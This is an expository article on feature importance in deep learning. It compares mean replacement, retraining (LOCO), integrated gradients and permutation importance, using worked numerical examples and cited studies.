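# Feature importance in deep learning: scoring inputs from one trained network and by retraining

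## What it means to say that one input matters more than another

Feature importance is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning that assign a number to each input of a predictive model to show how much that input matters. Machine learning researchers call the inputs features, and statisticians call them variables or covariates. They can be any data the model takes in, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the passages of a text. In a simple linear equation, the coefficients provide much of the information needed to judge each input's importance. A neural network, the kind of model used in deep learning, computes its prediction through layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Each input affects the prediction through many weights, so measuring its importance requires a further calculation.

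Some methods of scoring an input's importance keep one trained network fixed and compute its gradients or disturb its inputs. Others train further networks, for instance without the input in question, and compare how well they predict. The results often disagree. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) used 731 days of data to predict bicycle rentals from 12 inputs, such as temperature, season and humidity. Their model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), explained 90% of the variance in rentals on test data. They scored the inputs by permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values without retraining the model, and by leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which retrains the model without the input. Temperature, season and humidity were among the top six on both lists, but in different places. An analyst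 looking for the most important input therefore gets two answers, though both calculations may be correct.

### Loss, risk and the scope of a score

Suppose a model f takes the inputs X = (X₁, …, Xₚ) and returns a prediction f(X) of an outcome Y. A loss function turns the prediction and the true outcome into a penalty. For numerical outcomes, the loss is usually the squared error, (Y − f(X))². For classification, it is often the cross-entropy, which grows as the predicted probability of the true class falls. Training adjusts the model's weights until the average loss on a set of examples is low.

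The risk of the model is its expected loss on a new example from the same population:

R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

A model's risk is its average loss over the whole population. We can't compute it exactly, but we can estimate it with the average loss on examples held back from training. Under squared error, no model can have lower risk than the conditional mean E[Y | X], the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs. This minimum risk is due to noise that the inputs cannot explain. A model's excess risk is its risk minus this minimum.

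Local importance scores measure how much an input matters to a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, while global scores measure how much it matters across a whole dataset. A rare symptom may have high local importance for the few patients whose diagnosis it settles, but low global importance across thousands of patients.

### What a model relies on and what an input can add

"Importance" can refer to two different quantities. One is how much a particular trained model's output or error depends on the input. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) calls this model reliance and measures it as the model's expected loss after scrambling the input, divided by its ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the input at all. The name fits equally well when a method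 uses a difference instead of a ratio, or outputs instead of losses.

The other quantity, population importance, is a property of the data. It is how much the input improves the best possible prediction, whatever model makes it. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call the two quantities "extrinsic" and "intrinsic". Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, use the terms predictive sensitivity and model necessity, and point out that classical regression has long had measures of both. The size of a regression coefficient reflects sensitivity. The t-statistic, which divides the coefficient by its standard error, reflects necessity because it shrinks when another input carries much the same information.

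The quantity an analyst needs depends on the decision. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary model that scores the risk of criminal reoffending, because such a model might use race or sex. The relevant quantity there is reliance, because one specific model scores the defendants, even if a different model could predict as well without those inputs. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to know whether measuring a certain biomarker is necessary for the best prediction of a disease. The doctor needs population importance, because the answer doesn't depend on how any one model uses the biomarker.

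Population importance has a compact definition. Take any set S of inputs and let R\*(S) be the lowest risk that any predictor can reach when it sees only those inputs. Let R\*(∅) be the lowest risk of a constant, a prediction that ignores every input. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define the predictive value of S as the fall from one to the other:

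v(S) = R\*(∅) − R\*(S)

Under squared error, v(S) equals the variance of E[Y | X_S], the part of the outcome's variance that the inputs in S can explain. Adding an input never lowers v, because the best predictor need not use it. The definition doesn't involve a trained model, but in practice researchers have to estimate v from trained models, whose shortcomings affect the estimate.

Given v, the importance of input j can still be defined in several ways. Its marginal importance is v({j}), what it is worth alone. Its conditional importance is v(all inputs) − v(all inputs except j), what it adds once the others are known. The Shapley value averages what the input adds over all orders in which the inputs could be added. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use a small example to show how much marginal and conditional importance can differ. The outcome is the product of two independent standard normal inputs,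 Z and W, plus noise, and a third input, Q, is a proxy for Z that has correlation ρ with it. All three inputs have zero marginal importance; knowing Z without W, for instance, doesn't help predict the sign of the product. Their conditional importance is 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. A screening study that tested the inputs one at a time would therefore discard Z and W, even though they generate the outcome.

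### How methods differ

A network trained on ten inputs cannot run on nine, so any method that measures the effect of removing an input must first define removal. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing methods can each be described by three independent choices.

The first choice is how to remove the input. The simplest way is to replace it with a fixed value, such as zero, a grey pixel or the input's average. Another is to average the model's predictions over many values of the input, drawn either from the whole dataset or only from values that are plausible given the other inputs. The most thorough way is to train a separate model that never receives the input.

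The second choice is the quantity to compare. Local methods usually compare the model's output for one example with and without the input, which doesn't require knowing the true outcome. Global methods usually compare the loss over a dataset. The distinction matters because an input can change predictions greatly without making them more accurate.

The third choice is how to summarise the model's behaviour on the 2ᵖ subsets of p inputs as one number per input. Many methods remove each input on its own from the full set. Others add each input on its own to the empty set, and Shapley values use every subset.

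In deep learning, the number of times a network must be trained also matters, because each training can take a lot of computation. That number depends mostly on how the method removes inputs. With 100 inputs, a method that works on the trained network needs one training, leaving out each input in turn needs 101, and training a separate model for every subset needs about 10³⁰.

| Method | Removal | Quantity compared | Summary | Trainings for p inputs |
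|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean replacement | The input's average takes its place | Loss over a dataset | Each input singly | 1 |
| Permutation importance | Values from other examples take its place | Loss over a dataset | Each input singly | 1 |
| LOCO | A new model never receives it | Loss over a dataset | Each input singly | p + 1 |
| Shapley values, separate models | New models never receive it | Loss over a dataset | Average over all orders | up to 2ᵖ |
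| Shapley values, single model (SHAP) | Predictions average over the missing inputs' values | One prediction | Average over all orders | 1 |

Gradient methods fall outside the scheme because they remove no inputs. A gradient is the rate at which the network's output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Covert and colleagues describe such methods as using infinitesimal perturbations. Training several networks on the same inputs and comparing their scores also removes no inputs.

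### One equation, two rankings

A three-input example is enough to make the two quantities disagree. The equation comes from a simulation by Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, who also included three inputs with no effect:

Y = 1.5 X₁ + 1.2 X₂ + X₃ + noise

Each input follows a standard normal distribution. X₁ and X₂ have correlation ρ = 0.9, and X₃ is independent of both. Suppose training has gone perfectly, so the network computes exactly 1.5 X₁ + 1.2 X₂ + X₃. Its risk under squared error is then the variance of the noise, and its excess risk is zero.

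Mean replacement sets one input of the trained network to its average and leaves everything else unchanged. (Gao and colleagues call this "dropout", which is also the name of an unrelated training technique.) With X₁ at its average of 0, the network returns 1.2 X₂ + X₃. The prediction loses the term 1.5 X₁, so the expected squared error rises by that term's variance, 1.5² = 2.25. The increase is 1.2² = 1.44 for X₂ and 1 for X₃. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ does not affect these values.

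If the model is retrained without X₁, its weights can change to make up for the missing input. The best prediction of X₁ from X₂ is 0.9 X₂, so the retrained model gives X₂ a weight of 1.2 + 1.5 × 0.9 = 2.55 and returns 2.55 X₂ + X₃. Apart from the noise, its error is 1.5 (X₁ − 0.9 X₂), where X₁ − 0.9 X₂ is the part of X₁ that cannot be predicted from X₂. That part has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the risk rises by 2.25 × 0.19 = 0.43. Retraining without X₂ instead gives X₁ a weight of 2.58 and raises the risk by 1.44 × 0.19 = 0.27. X₃ cannot be predicted from the other inputs, so retraining without it raises the risk by the full 1.

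| Input | Mean replacement in the trained network | Retraining without the input | Value alone, v({j}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2.25 | 0.43 | 6.66 |
| X₂ | 1.44 | 0.27 | 6.50 |
| X₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

X₃ ranks last by mean replacement and first by retraining. In the final column, which follows from the same equation, X₃ is again last by a wide margin, because X₁ alone carries nearly all the information about Y that the correlated pair contains.

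For an input with coefficient β and variance 1, whose only correlation is ρ with one other input, the general results are:

- mean replacement: β²
- retraining: β² (1 − ρ²)

With several correlated inputs, ρ² is replaced by the share of the input's variance that the best linear combination of the others explains. The two formulas agree when that share is zero. As it approaches one, the retraining score approaches zero however large the coefficient, while the mean-replacement score does not change. Bladen and colleagues found the same contrast between shuffling and retraining in linear models with any number of equally correlated inputs, and checked it in simulations with 3 to 12 inputs and 20 to 2,000 observations. They report that the formulas are also a reasonable approximation for random forests, although decision trees complicate the comparison because they split on one input at a time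 and tend to favour an input that shares its effect with another.

The scores differ because mean replacement produces a poor reduced model, meaning one that predicts without X₁. Its weight on X₂ is still 1.2, which was right only while X₁ was present, whereas the best reduced model has a weight of 2.55. The two predictions differ by 1.35 X₂, and the variance of that difference is 1.82, which equals the gap between the scores (2.25 minus 0.43). Zhao and Williamson give the general rule for squared error. When a full model and a reduced model are compared, the measured importance equals the population importance, plus the excess risk of the reduced model, minus the excess risk of the full one. The rule also holds for nonlinear models. With retraining, therefore, a reduced network that trains badly makes its missing input look more important than it is, and a full network that trains badly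 makes that input look less important.

Population importance can sometimes be measured without a second training. The trained network also gives 0.43 if the method removes X₁ by averaging the network's predictions over the values of X₁ that are plausible for the observed X₂. Those values centre on 0.9 X₂, so the average prediction is 2.55 X₂ + X₃, exactly the retrained model. Ewald and colleagues state the general result that, for a model that is optimal under squared error, averaging in this way gives the same predictions as an optimal refit. This requires knowing, or modelling, how the inputs depend on one another.

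Researchers disagree about which column of the table should be called importance. Gao and colleagues take population importance as the truth and conclude that mean replacement can greatly overestimate it. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) holds that LOCO and the Shapley value substantially underestimate importance in a simulation where the outcome is 5 cos(X₁) + 5 cos(X₂) plus noise and the two inputs are correlated. Every method in the comparison correctly ranked the inputs equal. Whether a method overestimates or underestimates importance depends on which quantity it is meant to estimate. If X₁ comes from a sensor that fails tomorrow and reports its average from then on, the existing network's error will rise by 2.25, even if retraining could have reduced the damage. If the owner is deciding whether to stop paying for the sensor and has time to retrain, the relevant increase is 0.43.

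The small retraining scores can mislead an owner who is considering giving up both sensors, because each score measures the loss from removing one input while the other stays. Removing both loses 6.93 of the total explainable variance of 7.93, far more than the sum of the separate scores, 0.43 and 0.27, which is about 0.70. Mean replacement also gives 6.93 for the pair, since X₃ has no information about either input and retraining therefore has nothing to recover. The separate mean-replacement scores add up to only 3.69, which is also well below the loss for the pair. It is safer to score strongly correlated inputs as a group.

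Mean replacement has a different weakness in that its result holds for only one network. A second network could compute 2.55 X₂ + X₃ although X₁ is available to it. Its excess risk would be 0.43, about 5% of the explainable variance, and the corresponding network at a correlation of 0.99 would have an excess risk of only 0.04. An analyst with finite test data might be unable to tell such a network from the best model. Yet its reliance on X₁ is zero, and at the original correlation its reliance on X₂ is 6.50, compared with 1.44 for the first network. The population importance of both inputs is unchanged, because the data are the same.

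## Reading gradients from one trained network: integrated gradients

During training, backpropagation works backwards through a network's layers to find how the loss would change with each weight. It can also find the gradient of the network's output with respect to each input, which measures how the output would change with that input. One forward pass and one backward pass through a trained network give this gradient for every input. For an image classifier, the output is usually the score of the highest-scoring class, and the inputs are the pixel intensities. Researchers display the gradients as an image called a saliency map.

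In a linear model, the gradient with respect to an input is its coefficient, and the coefficient times the input's value is the input's contribution to the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered using the same product for neural networks, and showed with a one-input network why it fails:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. So f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, which researchers call saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 is the only reason f rose from 0 to 1. Similarly, when an image classifier is already almost certain of its answer, small changes to the decisive pixels can barely change its output, and the gradient may highlight irrelevant pixels instead. Sundararajan and colleagues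 illustrate this with a picture of a fireboat.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the problem by collecting gradients on the way to the input as well as at the input itself. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, which for images is usually entirely black, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image x. With a black baseline, this amounts to fading the picture in from darkness. The score of pixel i is its total change along the path multiplied by its average gradient along the path:

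IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output for the chosen class, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the one-input network with a baseline of 0, the path passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is ½. The score is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the increase in f from the baseline to the input.

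The match is an instance of a general property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores of all input features add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline. If a classifier's output for "fireboat" is 0.95 on an image and 0.01 on the black baseline image, the pixel scores sum to 0.94. This property, called completeness, lets an analyst add up scores over groups of features. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46% of one molecule's prediction score, and all other pairs for −3%.

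In practice, a computer replaces the integral with the average gradient at m evenly spaced points on the path. Five points in the one-input example give gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a score of 0.8, while 25 points give 0.96. Because of completeness, the analyst can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output, and can add points if the two differ too much. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to Aurora, a much larger network that forecasts weather, and found a discrepancy of about 1% or less in most cases.

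Each point on the path requires one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has. Replacing pixels one at a time would take 10,000 forward passes for a 100 by 100 image. Scoring 10,000 images at 50 points each takes 500,000 backward passes, about half as many as one epoch of training on a million images, and training usually takes many epochs.

Paths other than a straight line also give complete scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line partly because it gives the same score to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have the same values. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method with this property. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and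 gives four new sets of conditions that single out the method. These conditions don't settle every case. If the function is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

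### How the baseline changes the answer

In the saturated network, the input x = 2 has a score of 1 relative to a baseline of 0. It has a score of 0 relative to a baseline of 1, because f(1) and f(2) are equal. Both scores satisfy completeness.

The choice of baseline visibly affects the pixel scores for an image. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero, even if it belongs to a black cat that the network has correctly identified. With a white baseline, the cat's pixels can have nonzero scores, but white pixels score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a near-zero output. They say that both a black image and random noise can meet this description, and they prefer black partly because it may produce cleaner visualizations of the scores.

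For tabular data, the baseline is usually either zero or each input's average. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a network on an outcome that was the sum of four effects, one of them from an input X₂ with a coefficient of 1 and a mean of 2. Relative to zero, X₂ contributes about 2 to a typical prediction. Relative to its mean, it contributes about nothing, and its score reflects only how the example departs from the typical one. The ranking of inputs for a single example can therefore depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, argues that they all depend on assumptions like the choice of baseline, and that researchers should report these assumptions with the heatmap or ranking.

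### Related methods

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many copies of an image, each with different random noise added. This removes much of the speckle that makes plain gradients hard to read. If the maps are plain gradients, the average still measures sensitivity near the input, so the scores do not add up to a change in output.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. The resulting maps are sharp, but they no longer show the gradient of the function the network computes. The saturation problem also remains, because an input with zero gradient still scores zero.

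DeepLIFT compares how strongly each unit in the network responds to the input and to a baseline, and passes these differences back layer by layer. It handles saturation because the difference between the two responses can be large even where the gradient is close to zero. Like those of integrated gradients, its scores add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the scores can depend on how a network is built. They constructed two networks that return the same output for every input and showed that DeepLIFT gives the inputs different scores in each. Integrated gradients gives the same scores in both because it uses only the gradients of the overall function.

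Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Versions differ in the rule they use to divide the score. According to earlier work that Koenen and Wright cite, the most basic rule gives the gradient times the input on a ReLU network. The objection about equivalent networks also applies to this method.

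*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) partly explains why these methods often produce similar scores. It considers methods that are complete for a given baseline, give zero to inputs with no effect, and give a weighted sum of two models the same weighted sum of their scores. For a smooth model, the score any such method gives an input equals the gradient for that input times its difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. A linear model has no curvature, so all such methods give the same scores for it.

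### From single predictions to a ranking

Integrated gradients gives local scores. To rank inputs over a dataset, the analyst decides how to handle the signs of the scores, then averages them over many examples. In the three-input example, the trained network computes 1.5 X₁ + 1.2 X₂ + X₃ and every input has an average of 0. With that average as the baseline, the score of X₁ in each example is 1.5 times its value. The plain average of the scores is zero for all three inputs because positive and negative scores cancel. Averaging the squared scores gives 2.25, 1.44 and 1, the same numbers as mean replacement, and averaging the absolute values gives 1.20, 0.96 and 0.80.

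The exact agreement with mean replacement depends on the network being linear and well trained. Integrated gradients does not use the true outcome, so it measures an input's effect on the predictions, not on their accuracy. Like mean replacement, it ignores the correlation between X₁ and X₂, and its scores hold for only one network.

Other choices can change the ranking even when the network stays the same. Changing the baseline for X₃ from 0 to 2 raises its mean squared score from 1 to 5 and moves it from last place to first. Averaging squares instead of absolute values can also change the ranking when an input's contributions vary in size across examples. Suppose one input contributes 10 to the prediction in one example out of a hundred and nothing in the rest, while another contributes either 0.5 or −0.5 in every example. The first input ranks higher by mean square (1 against 0.25) but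 lower by mean absolute value (0.1 against 0.5).

Averaging over examples hides whether an input raised or lowered the network's output and which examples it mattered in. It also requires an input to mean the same thing in every example. A table column does, but a given pixel may show sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next, so a global ranking of pixels is rarely useful for an image classifier.

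Weather models are an intermediate case, since their inputs are maps of named quantities at fixed places. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) add up the absolute scores of each quantity over the whole map and divide by the total, which gives its share of the attribution for one forecast at one place. They examined a network's forecasts as Hurricane Laura moved inland in August 2020. For an accurate temperature forecast, the temperature at the same altitude six hours earlier had by far the largest share. For a poor rainfall forecast, shares were nearly equal across the ranking. Atmospheric conditions at higher altitudes ranked highest, moisture and wind were marginal or absent, and earlier rainfall was not in the top ten. Lucatelli and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the network may have relied on correlations with large-scale circulation instead of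 the processes that produce rain.

### Do the scores recover known effects?

With real data, nobody knows the correct attribution. Koenen and Wright therefore generated data in which the outcome was a sum of separate effects, one per input, plus noise, so they knew what each input contributed to every outcome. They could then check whether the scores rose and fell with those contributions. In their main comparison, they trained 200 networks on 12 inputs with weak, medium and strong effects, and repeated this for continuous, binary and categorical inputs.

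Plain gradients and SmoothGrad failed this test. For continuous inputs, their correlation with the true contributions varied around zero, and for binary inputs it was strongly negative. The gradient times the input did well when effects were linear and worse when they were not. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and methods that approximate Shapley values by averaging over many baselines tracked the true contributions closely in all the settings. The Shapley approximations were somewhat better at picking up weak and medium effects. In a separate experiment that varied how the data were scaled, methods with a baseline of zero did worse when the inputs were not centred on zero. Using each input's average as the baseline corrected this.

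The methods ranked differently when Koenen and Wright tested how well they identified which inputs mattered at all. They generated 20 inputs, only ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether those ten had the largest absolute scores in each test example. For linear effects and categorical inputs, plain gradients separated the two groups almost perfectly. Integrated gradients with the average as baseline did markedly worse, although it had tracked the contributions well. For a linear effect, the gradient is the coefficient, which is the same in every example. It therefore cannot show how contributions vary, but it clearly distinguishes a coefficient of 1 from a coefficient of 0. The integrated gradient of an important input is close to zero whenever the input is near its average. Averaging squared scores over many examples before ranking should reduce that problem.

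The simulations left out correlated inputs and interactions between inputs, the conditions in which measures of importance differ most. Good results in the simulations therefore don't show that the scores would be equally accurate on ordinary data.

### Randomising the weights

Saliency maps can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no training or classifier. They proposed two tests. One replaces the trained weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can fit only by memorising them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that explains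 what a network has learned should give different maps in each comparison.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. In a picture of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The formula accounts for both results because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel's distance from black, so bright pixels tend to have large positive or negative scores even when the gradient is random.

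Later work has questioned how much the tests can establish. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Binder and colleagues, which found that similarity can stay deceptively high because some of the image's structure survives when randomisation starts from the output. High similarity is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it seemed in 2018.

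The measure of similarity can also mislead. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied the test to several methods on an image classifier, including a map built into the classifier. After full randomisation, the built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, which suggests almost no change, but the top tenth of its image patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Integrated gradients changed most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. Koprolin and colleagues also found that full randomisation removed the learned structure from the maps for the Aurora weather model.

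The test can still identify suspicious methods. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked the pixels almost identically before and after the last three layers of an image classifier lost their trained weights. But passing the test is only weak evidence in a method's favor, since the plain gradient passes and still gives a score of zero to the only input of the saturated network.

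### A limit on complete and linear methods

Users often want to know what would happen if an input changed. A rejected loan applicant may see that income has a positive score and conclude that a higher income would improve the chance of approval. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proved that for a broad class of models this inference can be no better than guessing.

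Two one-input models show why. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2. Model A is x/2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 1 as x goes from 1 to 2. Both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so every complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both models. But at x = 2, a small increase in x raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B. The gradients there, ½ and −1, give the correct direction in both cases.

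The theorem generalises this construction. It applies to any example, any input and any two ways the model might behave in a small range around the input's current value, such as rising and falling. A user who knows only the input's score has to decide which behaviour the model has. The user's success rate for each behaviour is defined as the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that behave that way. By the theorem, the two success rates add up to at most 1, a total the user could also achieve by tossing a coin.

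It has these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify.
- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. A black baseline usually does.
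- The class of possible models includes functions that have either behaviour within the range and consist of a few linear pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks can represent such functions.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all such models, and networks trained on real data might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On the tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the example, sometimes did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. For integrated gradients, a baseline of zero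 was generally worse than one that set every input to its minimum, but an analyst could not have known this beforehand.

The result doesn't affect the completeness guarantee. In both one-input models, the output changed by 1 between the baseline and the input. It is a mistake to treat that total as evidence of how the output would respond to the next small change in the input.

More recent work shows that replacing integrated gradients with plain gradients is only a partial solution. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. If we know only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative in this sense. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient correctly gives the direction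 of a very small change, but the function could bend immediately beyond that point. The gradient becomes informative if the model's gradients and curvature are known to be small, or if the developer vouches that the explanation holds throughout a region around the example. Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond to the difficulties by dropping the requirement of completeness. They keep a form of linearity and construct scores from those of very simple functions.

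To learn how a specific change to the input affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the network again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a network is sensitive to changes of 5% in ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. The test would never raise a false alarm and would detect a change of more than 1% in the output over 90% of the time, if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can vary.

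## Shuffling one input of a trained network: permutation importance

Permutation importance is the rise in a trained model's error when an analyst shuffles one input's values across the examples and leaves everything else unchanged. Unlike integrated gradients, it measures how an input affects the accuracy of the predictions. Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) introduced the method for forests of decision trees, in which each tree learns from a random sample of the data and the leftover examples can serve as a test set. The method works for any kind of model because it requires only predictions from the model.

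The calculation for input j has four steps:

1. Compute the network's average loss on a set of examples, preferably ones held back from training.
2. Shuffle the column of values for input j. Keep the other columns and the outcomes as they were.
3. Run the same network on the altered examples and compute the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second. Repeat with several random shuffles and average the results.

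In symbols, the score estimates

PIⱼ = E[ L(Y, f(X′ⱼ, X₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the inputs except j, and X′ⱼ is the value of input j from another example chosen at random. Ten inputs, 2,000 examples and five shuffles take about 100,000 forward passes. Held-out examples are preferable because a network may have used an irrelevant input to memorise its training examples. Shuffling that input would raise the loss on those examples, although the input is no help with new ones.

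For a linear model that matches the true equation, the score has a simple form. Replacing Xⱼ with X′ⱼ adds β(Xⱼ − X′ⱼ) to the prediction error, where β is the input's coefficient. Xⱼ and X′ⱼ are independent draws from the same distribution, so their difference has twice the variance of either one. Under squared error,

PIⱼ = 2 β² Var(Xⱼ)

The three-input example therefore gives 4.5 for X₁, 2.88 for X₂ and 2 for X₃. These are exactly twice the mean-replacement scores, because shuffled values add variation and a constant average does not. Like mean replacement, shuffling ignores the correlation between X₁ and X₂. One advantage is that shuffling uses only values that occur in the data, whereas mean replacement would set a yes-or-no input coded as 1 or 0 to its average of, say, 0.4.

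Occlusion applies the same idea to images. The analyst covers one patch of a picture with a grey square, records how far the score for the correct class falls, and moves the square across the picture to map these drops. Unlike permutation importance, occlusion uses a fixed replacement instead of values from other pictures, and its result is local, meaning that it applies to a single image.

### Ten inputs with known coefficients

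Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested permutation importance on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. The outcome is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + 0 X₆ + 0.5 X₇ + 0.8 X₈ + 1.2 X₉ + 1.5 X₁₀ + noise

Each input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. For the true equation, the formula above gives a permutation importance of 0.167 for each of the first five inputs, 0.24 for X₉ and 0.375 for X₁₀. The inputs are all independent except X₁ and X₂, whose correlation Hooker and Mentch varied.

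They generated 2,000 observations and trained a random forest, a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units, and a linear regression. They ranked the inputs by permutation importance on the training data and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations (50 according to the text, 10 according to a figure caption). When the inputs were independent, the three models agreed on the correct order, with the first five inputs tied. When X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked them above X₃, X₄ and X₅, although all five have the same coefficient. Both models also often ranked X₁ and X₂ above X₉, which has a larger coefficient. The linear regression kept the correct order.

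The error appeared only when the inputs were correlated and the model was flexible enough to depart from a straight line. Correlation alone can't explain the error, since the true equation gives the same scores at any correlation.

In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of X₁ and X₂ to 0.8, so that both should rank below X₃, X₄ and X₅. With small samples, even a weak correlation pushed the pair above those three. Larger samples removed the effect when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In the strong case, the pair's average rank, counted from the least important input, fell as the sample grew to 5,000 but never went below 5, while the coefficients imply a rank of 4.

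### Predictions where there are no data

Hooker and Mentch attribute the errors to extrapolation, meaning predictions for combinations of inputs unlike any in the training data. If a medical dataset records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men about as often as records of pregnant women. The network still returns predictions for the pregnant men, although it was trained on no examples like them.

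They illustrate the problem with two inputs. The outcome is X₁ plus noise, while X₂ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. All the observations therefore lie near the diagonal of a square, where the two inputs have similar values. Shuffling X₂ might move an observation from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), a corner with almost no training data, although the right prediction is still 0.9.

A decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training observations in each one. Every rectangle must contain observations, so one that covers the empty corner must also reach the diagonal. In some trees it reaches up to observations near (0.9, 0.9) and the prediction is about right, but in others it reaches left to observations near (0.1, 0.1) and the prediction is far too low. The second kind of rectangle arises when a tree splits on X₂, which happens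 often because X₂ is a good substitute for X₁ along the diagonal and a forest usually considers only a random selection of inputs at each split. If a quarter of the trees predict 0.1 and the rest predict 0.9, the forest's prediction drops to 0.7. The squared error then rises, and X₂ gets a positive score although it has no effect on the outcome.

Neural networks have a different problem. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of the same kind, predictions varied much more between networks in the empty corners than near the diagonal. Under squared error, erratic predictions raise the loss whether they are too high or too low, so they also inflate the score.

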